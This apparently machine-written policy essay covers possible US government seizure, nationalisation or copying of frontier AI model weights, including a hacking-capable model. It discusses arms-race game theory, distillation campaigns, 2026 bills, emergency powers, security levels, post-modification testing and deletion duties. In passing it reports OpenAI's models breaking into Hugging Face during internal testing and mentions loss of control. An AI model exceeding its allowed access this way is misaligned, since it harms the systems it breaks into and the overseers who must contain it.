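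Secrecy would not necessarily help. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025), when a state tries to build superintelligence first, its rivals can keep up if they can steal its work, but have more reason to attack before the project is finished if they can't. This complicates the case for government custody, because supporters claim better security as its main benefit.

The dilemma depends on rivals believing that the model would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A hacking model would be unlikely to, because it would probably leave a nuclear power able to retaliate. It could still alarm rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues include a cyberweapon that can suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure among the "superweapons" that would let a state subdue its enemies without overcoming their nuclear deterrent.

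Rivals might also misjudge what the state had taken. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that governments can count missiles but have no reliable way to measure AI capabilities. Two states could each believe they were ahead, or one could fear a surprise attack that the other was unable to launch. In a crisis, even an unjustified fear might make a government act first.

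Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think that states can avoid a race. They argue that superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Their example, read so that it fits a trust dilemma, gives each side 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

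Let *p* be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* points on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when 10*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, or when *p* is above one-ninth (about 11 per cent), so it can be the better choice even for a state that thinks the other will probably race.

This reassuring result depends on the low value assigned to racing alone. If the lone racer got 9 points, *p* would have to exceed 50 per cent, and if it got 10 or more, holding back would never be the better choice. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because a race could lead to war, loss of control of the AI, or the end of democracy in the winning country. Officials who take those dangers less seriously would assign a higher value and reach the opposite conclusion.

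A seizure could change each side's estimate of *p*. If Washington took over a leading developer and began concentrating its researchers and chips at a guarded site, Beijing would probably conclude that the United States was racing. Beijing might conclude the same if Washington had seized a model to keep it out of use, because the two kinds of seizure could look much the same from abroad.

The government could try to prove its intentions by inviting inspectors. Katzke and Futerman think states could verify a ban on superintelligence, because the necessary data centres would be huge and easy to distinguish from most civilian ones. They are pessimistic about broader AI arms control because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Hacking models present this difficulty, since the same weights can defend a power company or attack one. To know which the state was doing, inspectors would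 have to learn a lot about a secret programme.

A seizure might also slow the country that made it. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that nationalisation would let competitors take the lead, because private companies built the strongest models and governments have a poor record with advanced software. If he is right, a takeover could alarm rivals while making the American developer less able to stay ahead of them. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so provoking it would be an avoidable mistake.

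Smaller interventions would look less like a bid for dominance. A rated order for extra computing time looks like ordinary defence procurement, and obtaining a copy of an existing model for defensive work is not obviously an attempt to dominate. A government would find it much harder to explain taking over a whole laboratory in other terms.

### How long a monopoly would last

Even if rivals did not interfere, the state would probably not have the only such model for long. Other developers can make similar discoveries independently or copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities this way, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee the same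 month.

These campaigns did not require any weights, so a government can guard the weights perfectly and still lose some of what makes them valuable. We cannot tell from the campaigns how much of a later model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, came from Claude, because Chinese developers have plenty of skill of their own.

Who holds the model affects this risk. If the state had the only copy and kept its answers secret, foreign laboratories would have no new answers from it to train on. If the developer continued to sell the model, the laboratories could keep collecting answers. If several firms licensed it, the laboratories could query several services, and each firm would see only part of the campaign.

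In an August essay, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) put open and Chinese models only a few months behind the leading laboratories. December's reports about cryptography research cited a similar gap of 90 days. Neither figure is precise, and the gap may be wider in hacking, where Kimi K3 did much worse than the strongest closed models in the joint British and American test.

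Suppose rivals would match the hacking model 90 days after its completion, and an agency that seized it immediately needed 30 days to install and approve it. The agency could then use the model for 60 days before rivals caught up. If rivals needed 270 days, it would have 240. Either could be enough time to find and fix serious flaws in the software that runs power grids, provided the agency made that its priority. If it instead collected flaws for its own attacks, defenders would be no better prepared when other countries caught up.

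When a rival publishes comparable weights, the monopoly ends, and anyone, including criminals, can get similar capabilities. A government that wanted to stay ahead would then have to seize each new model from the developer, and doing that every few months would amount to running the company.

### Who wants nationalisation

In 2026, people with very different politics called for nationalisation or predicted it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had already predicted in 2024 that by 2026 or 2027 officials would be asking whether they needed a government project to build human-level AI.

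Some of the predictions came from the industry. In March, Altman said "it might be better if building AGI [artificial general intelligence] were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. He also said he did not know what would happen. Alex Karp, chief executive of the military software company Palantir, warned that firms would bring nationalisation on themselves if they took people's jobs and also refused to help the armed forces. In June, he said he had been telling other technology executives for six months that nationalisation was coming.

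Politicians mostly discussed public ownership of shares in AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI firms. The firms would pay it in shares to a public fund, which would give Americans dividends, votes and board seats. Three days later, President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Altman had already been privately pitching a government stake to officials.

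A large public shareholder could vote on how a company handled a dangerous model, but would not automatically get a copy of the weights or be able to see how customers used the model. The Sanders plan would therefore create no new target for thieves. It might even add a check on emergency orders if the directors the fund appointed were independent of the president.

The demands for outright public control came from writers. Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the United States should take over OpenAI and Anthropic if they fail in the financial markets. They would turn the research side into something like the national laboratories and run the computing side like a public utility. They hope democratic oversight would make the most important models open. Openness would suit most uses of AI, but publishing the hacking model's weights would be a serious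 mistake.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in a column at the end of October, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), which called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. After readers took this as a proposal to rescue the companies, Ackerman's follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), suggested giving the owners $20 and bus fare. The Fifth Amendment would almost certainly require much more compensation than that.

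Opponents also came from different camps. David Sacks warned that nationalisation would speed up a merger of corporate and government power, and could leave Americans with a social credit system like the one he attributed to China. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argued that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central control. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accused Republicans of hypocrisy for giving the government stakes in private firms.

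The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cautions that the word "nationalisation" can obscure as much as it clarifies. Governments can gain a great deal of control without buying or seizing anything. According to a summary of Wong and Shroff's Atlantic article, *What happens if America nationalizes AI*, a "soft nationalization" is already under way through military contracts, board appointments and federal officials working inside the laboratories. Soft nationalization is more likely than a formal takeover because it avoids most of the compensation and much of the litigation. Outsiders would also find it harder to tell who could refuse an order to use the hacking model, since the developer would still appear to be in charge.

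## Proposals for limiting and structuring emergency powers

Several proposals in 2026 would change what the US government can demand of an AI developer. Most would help it stop a dangerous model or make developers guard their models better. The main exception, a bill to rewrite the Defense Production Act, would affect priority orders and perhaps demands for a copy of the weights.

### H.R. 7688 and its emergency trigger

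Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced H.R. 7688 in February 2026 with colleagues from both parties, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. The bill would renew the act until September 2031 and let officials use Title I only in response to a national emergency declared by the president, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency.

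The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats the emergency requirement as a condition on Title I in general, which would stop the government from placing rated orders in ordinary times. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) supports a much narrower reading, because it puts the requirement in section 101(b), beside the scarcity finding. That subsection covers only control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Under this reading, the Pentagon could still place a rated order for Claude, or try to demand a copy of one developer's weights, without an emergency. To cover those demands, Congress would need to put the requirement in section 101(a), which grants the powers.

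The president can currently use Title I when he considers it "necessary or appropriate" for national defence. The bill would delete "or appropriate", which would affect every order, but courts would probably still defer to his view of what is necessary.

The bill might make it easier to demand a copy of a model's weights. It would let agencies waive or revise their rules to speed up the purchase of "critical technologies". If that term covers AI models, agencies could waive the rule that lets a firm refuse to supply something it does not sell. That rule is a developer's best defence for weights it has kept in-house. The Commerce Department can already override it, but explicit authority from Congress would make an override harder to challenge.

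The bill would also limit control over general distribution to one year, with an extension of up to 180 days. This would meaningfully limit rationing of masks or steel but do little for model weights, because a model may be outdated long before 18 months have passed and the limit would not require the government to delete any copy it had. Another provision would bar the government from using the act to buy shares that brought its holding in a company to 15 per cent or more, so officials could not use the act to buy control of a laboratory.

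Congress has not decided whether to adopt these changes. In June, Davidson's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed attaching the whole bill to the annual defence bill, while Palmer's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed only a later expiry date. The House instead adopted an amendment from Representative French Hill. The House Republican Cloakroom's list of floor amendments, *H.R. 8800*, describes Hill's amendment as reauthorising the act but does not specify whether it includes the new trigger.

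The Congressional Research Service found no Senate counterpart to H.R. 7688 as of 13 August. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's defence bill with a Senate committee's version. That bill could plausibly renew the act, because Congress extended the act through the previous year's defence bill, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. That extension followed a lapse in October and November 2025, so another lapse after 11 December would not be unusual.

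### Powers to stop a model

A July 2026 bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a model. Export controls are a poor tool for this because they do not stop Americans from using the model. A domestic shutdown power could stop them without giving the government a copy, but it could also cut off hospitals and security firms that were using the model for defence.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues for options between those two extremes. The government used one in June, when it restored access to Mythos 5 for an approved list of organisations. A shutdown law could require officials to try a similar restriction first, or explain why it would not work.

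Rozenshtein explains that the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Commerce would still have to put a model under control first, but a developer could no longer argue that remote use falls outside export law. The Act would therefore have strengthened the government's case for the June order against Anthropic. It would not in itself create a standard for deciding which models are too dangerous, so it would not address the complaint that officials used export controls arbitrarily.

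Amodei's proposal addresses that complaint. It would let the government "block or deter deployment" of a model after an outside assessment, but not take the model. It would also require evidence from someone other than the official seeking the restriction.

Much would depend on who chose the assessors and what counted as an unacceptable risk. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about the second question in June, when both were considering the same bypass. A power over deployment would also miss risks that arise before release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so blocking a public release would not have prevented the break-in.

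### Voluntary commitments and security at the laboratories

The White House accord of 29 September relies on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply.

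These commitments give the government no new power to make any of the five demands. The auditors could eventually provide the kind of outside assessment Amodei wants, although a company that hires its own auditor may choose a lenient one.

Other proposals would protect the weights where they already are. In their November proposals to the president, Feldman and colleagues argue that Washington should not leave laboratories' security as a business decision for the companies to make. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, and the firms that host and run their models, to secure the systems they control. This requirement would cover cloud companies, which may hold the weights of models they did not make.

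*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that federal agencies publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and resemble those for nuclear facilities and biology laboratories. More modest amendments to the House defence bill would have the Pentagon assess how well existing security frameworks protect AI data centres from foreign spies, and give its AI contractors voluntary guidance on dishonest insiders.

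These measures would reduce the risk of theft without transferring the weights to the government. They would also weaken one argument for government custody, that companies cannot guard the weights well enough.

### When the government could take a copy

If Congress let the government compel a transfer, it could attach conditions, starting with a defined trigger. The trigger would stop officials from using an emergency power to win an ordinary contract dispute, as Hegseth threatened to do in February. The list of emergencies in H.R. 7688 would not reliably prevent that, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and have kept some in force for decades.

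The 1950 requisition law required findings that were a better test. Under a similar rule for AI, officials would have to identify the attack or failure they were facing and explain why they could not buy what they needed in time.

A narrow trigger may come too late, however. Agencies can take months to approve a system for sensitive material, so an agency that starts after an attack begins may not have the model running until the attack is over. Legislators could reduce this delay by funding preparation in peacetime. Agencies could install equipment, vet staff and practise with an open-weight model, and compel a transfer only in an emergency.

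Another condition would require officials to use the model on the developer's servers unless they could show that this would not work. This would avoid creating a second copy of the weights that thieves could target. The law would need an exception for wartime and isolated networks, but the armed forces do so much of their work on such networks that the exception could become the norm. Officials should therefore have to justify it for each task, since planning a military operation may require an isolated network but checking a hospital's software usually does not.

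### Who could hold it and how far it could spread

A minimum security level for recipients would prevent an agency from putting the weights on whatever system was ready. The law could specify a RAND security level (SL) or one of the proposed hazard levels. But the leading laboratories reportedly reach only about SL3, and government networks appear to have no published grade. A law requiring SL4 might therefore disqualify every recipient, but lowering the requirement to SL3 would permit systems that a foreign state could probably break into.

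A relative standard, requiring the recipient to be at least as secure as the developer, may be more practical. An independent examiner would check both. Even this would take time, and a government under attack might reasonably accept worse security for a few weeks if the alternative was a failing power grid. The law could allow that temporarily and name the official who had to approve it. The law should be much stricter about sharing the weights with other companies, because each one adds to the risk and most could do the work through the developer's service.

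Without limits on further copying, a lawful recipient could pass the weights to contractors or other agencies. The law could limit which sites may hold the weights and who controls the encryption keys, and require a new order before anyone adds a site. A limit on the number of copies would be hard to apply because every server that runs the model needs a working copy. The law would also need to forbid recipients from using the weights or the model's answers to train other models, since a rival could otherwise keep much of the benefit without keeping the file.

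These rules depend on honest records, because an agency's register would not include a copy that an administrator made secretly. Strict limits could also leave the agency without a spare site if an attack destroyed the first, so the rules should allow one encrypted reserve copy.

### Testing after a change

If the government or the developer changes a model under orders, independent testers should examine it for side effects before anyone relies on it. The testers would need to see any new training data, even if classified, and should not report to the officials who ordered the change.

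The objection to testing a modified model before use is that it causes delay. If a military needs a model to analyse malicious software this week and the model's safeguards keep blocking the work, a modified version would be useless after a month of tests. Officials could begin with a short set of tests and let a small group use the new version on systems where it could do little damage, then give it to more people as further results came in. This would not catch every problem, but it would limit the harm from those the first tests missed.

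A short test is least adequate for a model that can act without human approval, because the model might do serious damage before anyone noticed. Delay may be preferable for such a model, even in a crisis.

### A judge before the copy

Fast judicial review would address the mismatch between the minutes it takes to copy a file and the weeks it can take to win an injunction. American surveillance law already combines speed with review by letting the attorney general authorise surveillance at once in an emergency but requiring an application to a special court within seven days.

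That sequence would work badly for weights, because the judge's ruling would come after the copying. Congress could instead let officials use the model on the developer's servers immediately but require a judge's approval before they take a copy. A 48-hour deadline, like the one French judges have for urgent cases, would keep the wait short. If the developer's service was already down, the government could receive an encrypted copy immediately and get the keys after a judge approved.

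Judges might still approve almost every order. They would have two days to assess classified evidence about an unfamiliar technology, and few would want to refuse a government that said an attack was under way. An independent technical adviser with a security clearance would help, as would letting the developer's lawyers see the evidence. The review would be most useful against poorly justified orders, such as one issued without citing an attack or considering an obvious alternative.

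### Deletion when the emergency ends

A duty to delete the weights would stop a temporary power from becoming permanent and reduce the time thieves had to attack the second copy. Its value depends on the number of copies. In the earlier hypothetical example, if the agency deleted its copy after six months, the two-year risk of theft would fall only from 22 per cent to about 20 per cent. If the five licensees did the same, it would fall from 72 per cent to about 38 per cent.

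Those figures depend on the recipients deleting everything, which is very hard to verify. An inspector can watch staff destroy the keys to every registered copy, but cannot prove that nobody made another copy. The agency itself may not know whether one exists, as the theft of the CIA's hacking tools showed. The duty to delete would also have to cover retrained versions, which contain most of what was in the original.

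Agencies would have their own reasons to resist, since another attack might soon follow the first and officials would not want to repeat the whole procedure. They could ask for an extension, but a judge should have to approve it based on current evidence, because an agency can nearly always describe a future emergency in which the model would be useful.

Since nobody can prove complete deletion, the law should also specify who pays if the weights leak later. It could require the government to compensate the developer unless officials showed that the leak came from somewhere else. Small differences built into each recipient's copy might help investigators trace a leak, though a thief might remove them by retraining the model. Liability would give the agency a financial reason to guard the weights and keep as few copies as possible, although it would not recover weights that had leaked.
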